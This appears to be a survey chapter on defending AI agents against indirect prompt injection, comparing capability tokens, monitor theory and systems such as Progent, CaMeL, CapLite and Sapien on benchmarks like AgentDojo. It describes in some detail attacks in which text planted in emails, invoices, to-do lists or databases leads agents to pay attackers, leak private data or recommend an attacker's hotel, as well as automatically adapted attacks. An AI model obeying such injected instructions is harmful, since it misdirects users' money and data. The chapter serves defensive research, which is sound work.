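In Dennis and Van Horn's design, the operating system looks after the capabilities. Agents often use services on several machines, so developers usually implement a capability as a signed token, a short record that software can send from one machine to another. A token for deleting files might contain the permitted action, a folder, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a random number that identifies this token alone. The issuer adds a tag:

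> tag = HMAC(key, action ‖ folder ‖ expiry ‖ nonce)

HMAC is a standard function that computes a short code, called a tag, from a message and a secret key, and ‖ means the fields are joined. The issuer and the executor both have the key. If anyone without the key changes the folder or the expiry time, the tag no longer matches.

The executor recomputes the tag when a call arrives. It then checks that the token has not expired, that the nonce is unused, and that the action and folder cover the call's arguments. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration*, the executor rejected all 452 attempts to reuse a token.

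Even a simple expiry check can fail. The same study used signed, time-limited records for the agent's memory, and the check accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future because its calculated age was negative, and so below the maximum. The fix was to reject records dated more than five seconds ahead of the clock.

To narrow a token, the issuer signs a new one with tighter limits, such as one subfolder instead of the whole workspace, and refuses any request to loosen them. Revoking a token is harder because copies may exist. For capabilities that point to running software, Miller and colleagues describe a solution in which the owner gives out access to an intermediary that forwards requests. When the owner later stops the intermediary, everyone who received access through it loses that access at once. The intermediary can also narrow access by forwarding only some kinds of request. Signed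 tokens are usually given a short lifetime instead, and the executor checks them against a list of cancelled tokens.

Anyone who can read a signed token can copy it. Miller and colleagues compare this kind of capability to a physical key, which its holder can duplicate and give to anyone. If a token were in the model's prompt, an attacker could inject an instruction to email it to them. The safer design never exposes tokens to the model.

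### A test with tokens hidden from the model

*Instruction Self-Arbitration* tested this design on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software running the agent issued tokens before calling the model and never showed the model those tokens. When the model proposed a deletion, a gate compared the path in the call with the token's folder. Allowed deletions ran on a real set of files, and snapshots before and after each trial showed what had changed.

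In 750 of the 1,350 trials, the software rejected a forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned record before the model saw it. In the other 600, the text reached the model. Some of these trials used properly signed records containing an attacker's request to delete files, the kind a trusted but careless program might produce.

| Situation | Deletions |
|---|---|
| Attacker's request, no token issued | 123 attempts, none ran |
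| Attacker's request, token for one folder, target outside it | 83 attempts, none ran |
| Attacker's request, token for one folder, target inside it | Ran in 31 of 42 trials |
| Owner's request, token for the right folder | Ran in 120 of 150 trials |

The gate never allowed a deletion outside a token's folder. It blocked 34 attempts through a symbolic link, a file-system shortcut that appeared to be in the permitted folder but led out of it. A simpler check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34. The owner's requests failed mainly because a limit on output length cut some of Claude's responses short. With a higher limit, 144 of 150 succeeded, and so did 36 of the 42 attacks inside the permitted folder.

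The checks follow fixed rules, so the zeros confirm that the code worked as designed. They don't measure resistance to a determined attacker, who would look for mistakes in the code or for tools the gate did not cover. Gemini made three calls to a code-execution tool that was not on the gate's list. The sandbox did not execute them, but a real deployment might have.

The 31 successful deletions show the limit of the design. Hiding the tokens prevents theft, but the model no longer chooses which authority to use. It writes a path, and the software applies any token that covers that path. In Miller and colleagues' terms, this is still ambient authority, although only over one folder. The gate cannot distinguish a deletion the owner wanted from one the attacker requested, because the two calls are identical.

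The same study reports separate policy-routing trials in which attack success fell from 18.5% with no defence to 0.0% with full enforcement. Each figure comes from 750 attack trials. The defence filtered requests by a label stating where they came from, without using tokens, and blocked the attacks before the model ran. It also blocked every harmless privileged request that came from a user or a tool. This result shows that the filter can close a channel, but an agent that refuses its own user's privileged requests would be of little use for those tasks.

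### What a monitor can enforce in principle

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes which policies a monitor could enforce if its code had no mistakes. The monitor watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break the policy. It can use information about what has happened so far, but not about what the program will do later or would have done with different data.

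Let σ be a run, meaning the full sequence of steps a program takes, and let P(σ) be true if the run is acceptable. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

1. The policy tests each run separately. A system complies if P(σ) is true for every run σ it can produce.
2. A violation is permanent. If P is false for the opening steps of a run, it is false however the run continues.
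3. A violation happens at a definite point. If P(σ) is false, it is already false after some finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples is "never send a message after reading a file." The monitor for this policy needs only two states. It starts in one that allows every step, and when the program reads a file, it switches permanently to the other, which stops any attempt to send. Basin and colleagues (2012) note that access rules based on past actions also belong to this class, and the refund rule is one such rule.

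Blocking more runs can never violate a safety property. Two monitors in sequence therefore enforce both of their policies, so a complex policy can safely be built from simple ones. However, the theory doesn't account for utility, since a monitor that blocks everything also satisfies every safety property.

### Secrecy and failure to act

Secrecy fails Schneider's first condition. Suppose an agent has read a confidential file about a proposed merger, and an attacker has hidden an instruction to invite an outsider to a meeting at 10:00 if the merger is going ahead and at 11:00 if it isn't. The monitor receives an invitation for 10:00, which is an ordinary call. Whether the call leaks anything depends on what the agent would have done in another run, where the file said something different. Noninterference, the formal version of this requirement, is therefore defined by comparing runs.

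A monitor can still prevent the leak with a stricter rule that bans all outside messages and invitations after the agent reads a confidential file. The ban would also stop invitations that have nothing to do with the merger. Schneider's result therefore allows for monitors that protect secrets, but they must also block some harmless actions. Software that could rerun the agent with a different file would have more information, but it would not be the kind of monitor Schneider analysed.

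Failure to act is visible within one run, but it doesn't meet the third condition. Schneider's example is a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can ensure that the seller's next action is to provide the service, but it can't make the seller act. There is no point at which the seller has definitely broken a promise to provide the service eventually, because it could still do so at the next step. Likewise, when an agent never sends Maria's refund, the monitor has no forbidden call to block.

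Missing a deadline is a definite violation, but a monitor that only blocks actions can't prevent it. If a refund is due by Friday, the deadline will still pass if the monitor stops the agent on Thursday. Schneider uses a similar case to show that some safety properties are unenforceable too. The practical remedy is software that can act on its own, such as by sending the refund or alerting the user when the deadline is near. Monitors that can add actions can enforce some policies that can't be enforced by blocking alone.

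### Tests that nobody knows how to write

An agent that emails a misleading summary of a document presents a different problem. Whether the summary is faithful depends on the document and the email, and the monitor can have both before the agent sends the email. The violation happens at a definite step in a single run. With a reliable test for faithfulness, a monitor could enforce "never send an unfaithful summary" as it enforces a payment limit.

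Nobody knows how to write a test for whether a summary is faithful to its document as ordinary code, though there is no proof that such a test is impossible. Schneider's model assumes that a computer can evaluate every condition in a policy, but the result doesn't establish which human requirements people can express as such conditions. Code can already check parts of the requirement, such as whether every figure in the summary also appears in the document. A summary can pass that check and still attach a figure to the wrong year or omit the most important paragraph.

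A language model can compare the two texts, and Schneider's theorem doesn't rule it out as a monitor, because a model is also a program that returns an answer. But we lack a good argument that its answers always match what people mean by "faithful", including when an attacker has written one of the texts. Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyse therefore matters here.

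Exact rules have a milder version of the same problem. Schneider points out that a ban on sending after reading works only if the monitor recognises every way to send and read, including obscure ones. In the merger example, a policy that counts email as sending but not calendar invitations would let the secret out, even if the monitor enforced the written rule correctly.

Aljumaily and colleagues measured how much checks written in code can stop before they reach this kind of limit. They tested four monitors against 33 harmful attack variants. A tool allowlist let through 27, simple argument checks 18, and more careful argument checks six. A monitor that combined task-specific capabilities with a rule about confidential data let through one. In a separate simulation with a fully compromised model, attackers still succeeded against this monitor in 23% of episodes. The successful attacks put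 false statements into a report the agent was allowed to write, or a phishing link into an email it was allowed to send.

Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that more argument checking cannot reduce the remaining attacks. Their 13 tasks reasonably support this conclusion but don't prove it mathematically. A narrower tool that accepts no free text would stop some of these attacks. They also rate the remaining harm as low, at 0.69 out of 10 on average. The rating depends on which tool the attacker used, not on what the text said, so a false safety report receives the same score as a harmless note written to the wrong file.

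## Benchmarks with a live model behind the checks

Aljumaily and colleagues used a formula to decide how often their simulated model gave in to an attack. Other researchers run real models in simulated offices and banks, plant attacks in the data, and measure attack success and utility. In many of these tests a model also writes the rules that the monitor enforces.

### AgentDojo and the tool filter

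Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Its 97 tasks include paying a bill and inviting a colleague to Slack, and some need up to 18 tool calls. The simulated emails, web pages and bank records have marked places for an attacker's text. Pairing every task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases, and a program scores each one.

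The standard attack is a message telling the agent to carry out the attacker's task before the user's. When the message used the right names for the user and the model, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. The most effective defence was the tool filter, an allowlist of tools that the model writes for each request before the agent reads any outside data. The application then removes all other tools. This cut the attack's success rate to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only require reading data, while the attacker's goal requires changing something.

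In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-4o with a later version of AgentDojo and got 6.8%. When there was no attack, the filter also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 83% to 73%. These scores are now of historical interest because newer models follow this particular attack far less often, but the reasons the filter fails still apply.

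In 17% of the original cases, the tools the user's task needed were also enough for the attack. If the user wants to pay a bill, the filter has to allow `send_money`, and the attacker only has to change the account through the injected text. The filter also fails when the agent cannot know which tools it needs until it has read something. If the user gives several tasks in one session, an attacker could use injected text to instruct the agent to wait for a task for which the filter allows the tool the attack needs.

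Debenedetti and colleagues also describe an attack that no restriction on tools would stop. A user asks for a hotel recommendation, and one hotel's listing contains text telling the model to choose that hotel. The agent reads the listings, as the task requires, and recommends the attacker's hotel, making the same calls as an agent that gives honest advice.

### Five stricter systems

Later systems restrict the arguments and the order of calls as well as the choice of tools. The five described here all start from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. They differ in who writes the restrictions and how they handle values the agent has to look up.

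In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a policy for the task and ordinary code enforces it. In their example, a user asks the agent to do what Alice's email titled "TODOs for the week" requests. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name. One of the emails then tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows `send_email`, so the code blocks the call.

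Updating the policy during the run is risky, because the model has by then read outside text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead the model to relax its own rules. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

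> A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows no call that the old policy did not. Any other update needs approval from a person or a preset rule. When Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. They set the system to approve every update, so the result reflects the quality of the model's policies and not the approval step. They also state that Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

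*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a model plan all the calls in advance as a graph that records which calls depend on the results of others. During the run, the agent fills in missing arguments and may add calls that only read data, but not calls that change anything. If the plan already includes `send_money`, injected text can still supply the account. IPIGuard tries to prevent this by prompting the agent to handle any instruction it finds with a separate call, which the system reports as successful without running it. The injected task then appears finished, and the model should fill in the planned call with the user's values. This last step isn't guaranteed because it depends on the model's behaviour.

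*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a planned sequence of calls with a checklist of argument values. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist blocks a booking from London to New York. DRIFT allows unplanned calls that only read data, and a model checks whether other unplanned calls fit the user's intention. Another model removes conflicting instructions from tool results, partly because some injected text affects only the final answer, for example by telling the agent to suggest a particular hotel. DRIFT is therefore partly a monitor and partly a model-level defence.

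*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL, also from 2025, uses two models. The first model sees the request but no outside data, and writes a Python program containing the calls the task may need. The second model reads outside data, for example to summarise meeting notes, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every call against policies about those origins. Outside data can determine which branch of the program runs, but cannot add a new branch.

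This protection depends on the first model receiving only trusted instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents with their data policies switched off and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent got the details from a database agent and put the summary into its instructions to a notification agent. A line the researchers had planted in the database so became part of a trusted request, and the notification agent emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. None succeeded when the agents passed instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

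CapLite, the system by Xu and colleagues, doesn't let a model write any permissions. It works as follows:

1. A model that sees only the request and the tool documentation commits to a list of at most ten calls, with placeholders for values it has to look up. No later step can add a call that changes something.
2. The model looks up information with read-only tools.
3. Code extracts possible values for each placeholder from the results. For an authority argument, it keeps only values that the request states. The model chooses from what is left.
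4. The model writes any free text, such as the body of a message.
5. The monitor allows a committed call only if every authority argument exactly matches a value that the request states or the user has confirmed.

### The same attacks against all five

Xu and colleagues ran the five systems on 15 open-weight models. Thirteen are small, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, and the largest has 35 billion. Each model acted as the agent and wrote any policy, plan or program the defence required. The researchers used a later version of AgentDojo and selected the 929 cases in which the attacker's goal needs a tool call, so each defence faced 13,935 attacked episodes across the 15 models.

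| Defence | Successful attacks | Attack success rate | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 16.66% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 4.85% | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 3.12% | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 1.54% | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 0.14% | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
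| CapLite | 0 | 0.00% | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

In one banking episode, the user asked the agent to look for suspicious transactions and to change the password if it found any. The bank's data contained an instruction to send money to the attacker. With the model Qwen3-8B, the undefended agent and the one under DRIFT sent the money. Progent's policy blocked the payment, and IPIGuard made no transfer. CaMeL stopped with an empty answer. CapLite had planned the password change before reading anything, and made only that change. But it cannot make a planned call depend on what the agent finds, so it would have planned the same change even if the account had contained nothing suspicious.

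Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT let through more attacks because a model can write permissions that are too broad, such as a rule that allows `send_money` with any recipient. Xu and colleagues say such a system fails open. Progent let through attacks on 14 of the 15 models, IPIGuard on 13 and DRIFT on 11. Progent's policies were also too strict in places. They blocked 25% to 77% of the changes that agents attempted under attack, depending on the model, and fewer legitimate tasks succeeded even without an attack.

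CaMeL usually fails closed. If the model writes a program with a syntax error, the interpreter cannot run it, so both the user's task and the attack fail. On eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of episodes ended without a program that could run. For Granite-4.2-8B, one of the eight, the figure was 68% because the model returned no code. CaMeL lets the model try to repair its program up to ten times, which helps explain the high token count. Seventeen of the 20 successful attacks were on a single small model.

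Larger models did not write safer permissions. Among the Qwen3 models, attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% on the smallest to 14.2% on the largest, as the undefended agents also became easier to attack. The results show that developers shouldn't rely on a small local model to write its own permissions. The Qwen3 models tested are much weaker than the leading models of 2026, so how well those would write a policy remains untested here.

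Xu and colleagues also tested attacks that exploit two common assumptions. One is that calls that only read data are safe. On eight of the models, they injected instructions to open a web page on the attacker's site and include private page text in the address, so that fetching the page would send that text to the attacker. This worked in 85 of 168 episodes with no defence, 69 under IPIGuard and 21 under Progent. It never worked under CaMeL or under CapLite, which also checks the destination of read calls.

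The other assumption is that a matching name identifies the right object. The researchers planted a second record under the name the user had given, such as a file with the same filename. The attack succeeded in 49 of 104 episodes with no defence, 43 under IPIGuard, 32 under Progent and two under CaMeL. CapLite blocked all 104 because it accepts a record's identifier only if the user stated it. Xu and colleagues left out a looser rule that also accepted a matching name, because 23 of 103 attacks succeeded when they tried it.

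### What CapLite leaves open and what it costs

CapLite's zero follows from its design, because every attack in the main test needed a call or a destination that the user had not asked for. An audit of 25,452 recorded episodes found no violation of the rules. The rules do not restrict the text of a message, and injected text can also affect dates and times. The monitor checks only that each value appears somewhere in the request, so if the user gives two account numbers, it cannot determine which belongs to which payment.

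Xu and colleagues excluded 20 AgentDojo cases from the main count because the attacker only wanted a particular sentence to appear in the final answer, which CapLite does not protect. In one of these cases, a travel task, the agent repeated the sentence from a hotel review when it had no defense and when it ran under Progent, IPIGuard or CapLite. The CaMeL agent did not repeat it, because the model that plans its work never reads the review. The DRIFT agent stopped without giving an answer.

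Under attack, agents using CapLite completed 29.0% of tasks, compared with 50.2% for undefended agents. The gap was wider with the largest model, at 46.2% against 77.9%. Much of the loss comes from planning everything in advance. When there was no attack, 43% of CapLite's failures involved a plan that was wrong or lacked a call the task needed. In another 38%, the run finished without a block or an error but the agent still failed, often by answering a question wrongly.

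Between 8% and 12% of the failures happened because CapLite asked the user to confirm a value and the test had no user to answer. A real user could make some of these tasks succeed by confirming a recipient or channel. CaMeL did better than CapLite on two Gemma models that write working programs, because a program can repeat a step for every record or choose between actions.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

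AgentDojo's standard attack uses the same wording every time, but a real attacker can try something else when an attack fails. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that improves attacks automatically. A language model receives a ranked list of earlier attempts, with the number of times each succeeded. It suggests why some worked better than others and writes a new one, which the tool tests on the defended agent. After six rounds, the tool returns the best new attack. The attacker never sees the agent's reasoning and does not know which defence is in place.

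Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, using 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. Six of the defences change the prompt or filter what the agent reads. The other four are Progent, DRIFT, CaMeL and ROPE. ROPE blocks a sensitive argument unless its value comes from the user. Tests with fixed attacks overstated the effectiveness of the filters most. The PIGuard filter stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases.

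The systems that restrict calls held up better. On GPT-4o-mini, attack success against DRIFT rose from 2.6% to 6.4%, while Progent stayed near 8% and CaMeL at zero. DRIFT is probably more exposed because it relies on a model to recognise injected instructions during the run. The highest attack success rate against CaMeL on any of the five models was 1.8%, and all its failures were in the travel setting. Those failures may include the attack that asks for a sentence in the final answer, which needs no extra call.

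CaMeL's low attack rate came with a large loss of utility. Without an attack, agents using it completed between 26% and 53% of tasks, compared with 63% to 90% for undefended agents. Progent reduced utility much less on AgentDojo. But on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, both models tested completed fewer than 7% of tasks with Progent, compared with 47% and 37% when undefended.

### Requests that leave the decision to a document

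Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had specified:

- In a fully specified task, the request gives the action and all its details, such as changing the user's address to one written in the request. Questions that only require reading data also belong here.
- When parameters are open, the request names the action but leaves details to outside data. Paying the bill in a named file is an example, because the file contains the amount and the payee.
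- When the action is open, the agent has to find out what to do from outside data, as when the user asks it to complete every task on an online to-do list.

With no defence, the standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 43.3% of fully specified cases, 63.9% of those with open parameters and 87.5% of those with an open action. The corresponding rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 36.2%, 54.6% and 83.3%. The next table gives the rates for adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Ma and colleagues don't report separate rates for CaMeL.

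| Defence | Fully specified | Parameters open | Action open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

The open-action figures come from only four tasks and 24 cases. Three of those tasks are in the Slack setting and none of the fully specified tasks are, so the setting may explain some of the difference. Banking is the only setting with all three kinds of task. There, adaptive attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 13.9% of cases for the most specified tasks, 23.2% for the middle group and 66.7% for the least specified. This supports the same conclusion, but with even fewer cases.

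Delegation makes a rule harder to write because code no longer has an independent value to compare with the call, as in the earlier example of the plumber's bill. Ma and colleagues tried two attacks on a similar request. The standard attack put an obvious instruction in the file with the bill, and PIGuard removed it. The adaptive attack looked like part of an invoice, with a small fee and a notice that the payment account had changed. PIGuard left it in place, and the agent paid the attacker and told the user it had settled the bill.

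Progent's safeguard against wider permissions would not necessarily stop this payment. The request names no account, so for the agent to pay at all, the first policy would have to allow payments to any account. After reading the file, the model might narrow the rule to the account it found there. Because this change only removes permissions, Progent would apply it automatically, and the monitor would then allow payments only to the attacker's account.

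When the user's request leaves even the choice of action open, it doesn't determine which tools the monitor should allow. If a legitimate to-do list can include a payment, an email or a new calendar event, a rule that permits all legitimate lists also permits many hostile ones.

Progent and DRIFT still had low attack success rates on open-action tasks in AgentDojo, often because their policies or plans allowed only reading. An agent under such a policy can read a to-do list safely but cannot carry out the tasks on it. However, adaptive attacks succeeded against Progent in five of the 24 open-action cases on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. On AgentDyn, attacks against DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 14.0% of the 114 open-action cases, compared with 1.8% of fully specified tasks.

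An and colleagues argue that users should avoid telling agents to act on outside instructions. Following this advice would remove the hardest cases, but also much of the reason for having an agent. In the three AgentDojo settings that Ma and colleagues used, 40 of the 57 tasks leave the action or some of its details open. Developers can still support many of these tasks by having the user confirm the missing value, as CapLite does.

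### What a low attack rate can mean

A defended agent may have a low attack success rate because the model itself resists the attack. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases with no defence, so any defence on that model would look almost perfect. A weak model can also try to follow the attacker's instructions and fail to complete them. One of AgentDojo's attacker goals was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. This attack never succeeded against GPT-4o in the original tests, often because the agent did only one of the two.

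The wording of the attack also matters. Debenedetti and colleagues found that addressing GPT-4o's user by the wrong name cut the attack's success rate from 45.8% to 23.2%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero by having a model clean each tool result, and took this as evidence that the benchmark's attacks were too weak.

Some agents are safe only because they do very little. With DRIFT, no attack succeeded on four of Xu and colleagues' 15 models, but those agents completed only 4.7% to 9.5% of their tasks under attack. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded on Granite-4.2-8B, but that agent completed only 7.3%. Attacks on these agents would have failed even if the monitor had allowed every call, because the agents rarely made any.

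Xu and colleagues measured the contribution of CapLite's monitor by testing the system with and without it on eight models. The standard attack succeeded 1,258 times in 7,432 episodes against undefended agents, 106 times against CapLite without its monitor, and never against the complete system. Most of the reduction therefore came from the rest of the design, which includes committing to the calls before reading any outside data. The monitor stopped the remaining attacks, most of which needed only to change a value in a call the agent already planned to make.

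## How many attacks a policy still permits if the agent is hijacked

Attack success rates from live tests also reflect the model's own resistance and mistakes. Tiffany and colleagues isolate the monitor's contribution. They assume that the attacker already controls the agent, then ask whether the policy leaves any way to achieve the attacker's goal:

A policy permits an attack if some sequence of calls achieves the attack's goal and the policy allows every call in that sequence.

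Without a policy, every attack counts as a success under this definition, however well the model resists injection in practice.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separated the model from the monitor in another way. Five small models read injected instructions, and the test software recorded the next call each model chose, then submitted that same call to four authorisation systems. The models chose 2,054 calls outside the user's task. Under a system with broad permissions, 1,649 of these ran and 405 failed for reasons other than permissions. None ran under the three systems that limited the agent to the task's actions and resources, but only the 1,649 should count as attacks those systems prevented, because the other 405 would have failed anyway. Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions by hand and tested only calls the models chose, whereas Tiffany and colleagues had a model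 write the policy and considered any call an attacker could choose.

### What a Sapien policy can express

Sapien, the system they analysed, creates a new policy for each request. A policy is a pattern for a whole sequence of calls, much like the regular expressions programmers use to match text. For the refund request, it might look like this:

```
list_transactions@past . send_money(
    recipient = PREDICATE(sent_last_week),
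    amount    = PREDICATE(matches_payment))
```

The dot means "followed by", so the monitor denies any payment until the agent has read the transactions. The label `@past` stores the result of that call. The two predicates are short Python functions that compare the proposed recipient and amount with the stored result. Each predicate receives only its own argument, so if Maria and someone else had both sent money, this version would also allow a payment to Maria of the amount the other person sent.

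A pattern can also allow a choice of calls, repeated calls, or two interleaved jobs. Interleaving makes some calls ambiguous. If the user asks the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and answer Bob's question, an inbox search could belong to either job. The monitor keeps both interpretations open until a later call fits only one of them.

Some requests don't contain enough information for a complete policy. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on an online to-do list, the first policy allows only one call, to fetch the list, and leaves a hole for the rest. After the agent fetches the list, Sapien passes the list's text to the policy writer as a new request and puts the resulting rules in the hole. If the tasks are to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and email Alice a summary of some notes, the new rules allow those two messages and fix their recipients.

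Code cannot test whether the summary is faithful, so the policy can have a language model check only that. The model receives only the notes and the proposed email. Its answer can block a call but cannot allow one that the other rules forbid. An attacker who fools the model can therefore change what Alice reads, but cannot send the email to someone else.

### Who writes the policy

A language model writes the policy, and no person reviews it. In the experiments, the same model also ran the agent, but in separate calls. The first call drafts the policy using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, which includes the format of their results. A second call checks the draft against a list of common mistakes, such as forbidding a read-only tool the task needs.

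Filling a hole breaks this isolation because the writer then reads outside text. Tiffany and colleagues argue that a user who delegates to a to-do list has in effect made the list part of the request. Anyone who can edit the list can add a malicious task without using prompt injection. This argument is convincing for a list the user controls, but less so for a shared document where the user trusts some contributors and has forgotten that others can edit it.

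### How the analysis decides each case

The analysis assumes that the agent will propose any call the attacker wants and that models will answer every question as the attacker wants. If attacker-controlled text helps fill a hole, the hole is counted as permitting every tool. The only trusted model outputs are the initial policy and rules written from text the attacker could not control.

Tiffany and colleagues then apply three automated tests to each attack:

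1. If the policy completely forbids a tool the attack cannot do without, the attack fails.
2. If the policy allows the benchmark's own reference calls for the attack, the attack succeeds.
3. If another agent, given the policy and the goal, finds a sequence of allowed calls that works, the attack succeeds.

The researchers decided any remaining cases by hand. A working sequence proves that the policy permits an attack, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. The second test is also unavailable for many attacks. According to *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, AgentDojo has no reference calls for 340 of its 949 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal.

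This test is stricter than replaying reference calls because it includes a search for other routes. The gateway in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* blocked 523 of 588 attacks when reference calls were replayed, but a different sequence of calls might have achieved some of the same goals. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which the test software inserted the reference attack calls into a running agent. Only 18 of 609 attacks succeeded, but the paper describes its results as observed rates, not worst-case bounds, so that 3% is not directly comparable with Sapien's figures.

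### Results on two benchmarks

Besides AgentDojo, the analysis used Toolathlon, which Li, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *The Tool Decathlon* (2025). Its 108 tasks span 32 applications and 604 tools, and take about 20 turns on average. The requests are often vague, as real ones are. For example, the agent has to update a table of job candidates from their CVs and infer the right format from existing entries. Toolathlon measures ability and includes no attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote one or two attacker goals for each task, 212 in all. They chose goals that use the task's own tools and data.

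On the full Toolathlon suite with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien blocked 64.6% of attacks, while tool allowlists that a model wrote for each request blocked 32.4%. To save money, the other models were run on only 20 Toolathlon tasks with 40 attacks. The table gives the share of attacks blocked on AgentDojo's 949 pairs and on this smaller Toolathlon set.

| Model | AgentDojo, allowlist | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon subset, allowlist | Toolathlon subset, Sapien |
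|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policies that blocked the most attacks on AgentDojo and the fewest on the Toolathlon subset. Only nine attacks separate the best and worst models there, so that ranking means little.

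The allowlists let through between 13.2% and 17.3% of AgentDojo attacks. This is close to the 17% of original cases in which Debenedetti and colleagues found the task's own tools were enough for the attack. No tool allowlist can block those attacks without also breaking the task, so the models' lists were probably near the limit of what this control can do. The comparison is rough because AgentDojo has since grown from 629 cases to 949. All the new cases are in the office workspace, where *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the AI Safety Institute's modified version of the benchmark, added attacks that steal data in bulk.

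On Toolathlon, the allowlists did badly because the attacks rarely needed a tool the agent didn't already have. Sapien blocked about twice as many attacks as the allowlists did by restricting what the agent could do with its tools.

### The cost in completed tasks and time

These policies did not reduce task completion much. In runs without attacks, agents using Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents with no policy, depending on the model. On the full Toolathlon suite, their success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. On the 20-task subset, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it.

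Most of the lost tasks failed because the policy's writer guessed wrong about data it could not see. One policy required a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the request, but the database called the hotel "London Luxury". A tool allowlist can be worse because it must permit or forbid a tool outright. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The allowlist's writer left out `send_email` as too dangerous, and the task failed because the list asked for a reply. Sapien waited until the agent had read the list, then allowed an email only to the list's sender.

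The delay is a bigger drawback. The average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 seconds for an unrestricted agent. Writing the policy took about two-thirds of that time. The average Toolathlon task is much longer, so the increase was proportionally smaller, from 548 to 679 seconds. On Toolathlon tasks completed both with and without Sapien, agents needed about 20% fewer steps with it, perhaps because they could read the policy and use it as a rough plan. Checks written in code took less than a millisecond per step.

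On Toolathlon, agents could often work around a mistaken denial, and they resolved 84% of blocked calls within one retry. On AgentDojo, agents went on to make an allowed call after only 17 of 54 denials. Most of those denials blocked the only call that could have completed the task, such as a change to a scheduled payment.

### Which attacks remain

Tiffany and colleagues sorted the attacks that Sapien permitted into three groups. The counts below are calculated from their percentages. The AgentDojo counts combine all four models (3,796 tests), and the Toolathlon counts cover the full suite (212 tests).

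| Reason the attack succeeds | AgentDojo successes | Share of all AgentDojo tests | Toolathlon successes | Share of all Toolathlon tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic attack | 183 (82.1%) | 4.8% | 63 (84%) | 29.7% |
| Loose policy | 4 (1.8%) | 0.1% | 12 (16%) | 5.7% |
| Unrestricted reading | 36 (16.1%) | 0.9% | 0 | 0% |
| All | 223 | 5.9% | 75 | 35.4% |

Semantic attacks make up about 5% of all attacks on AgentDojo and 30% on Toolathlon, but their share of the successful attacks is similar on both benchmarks.

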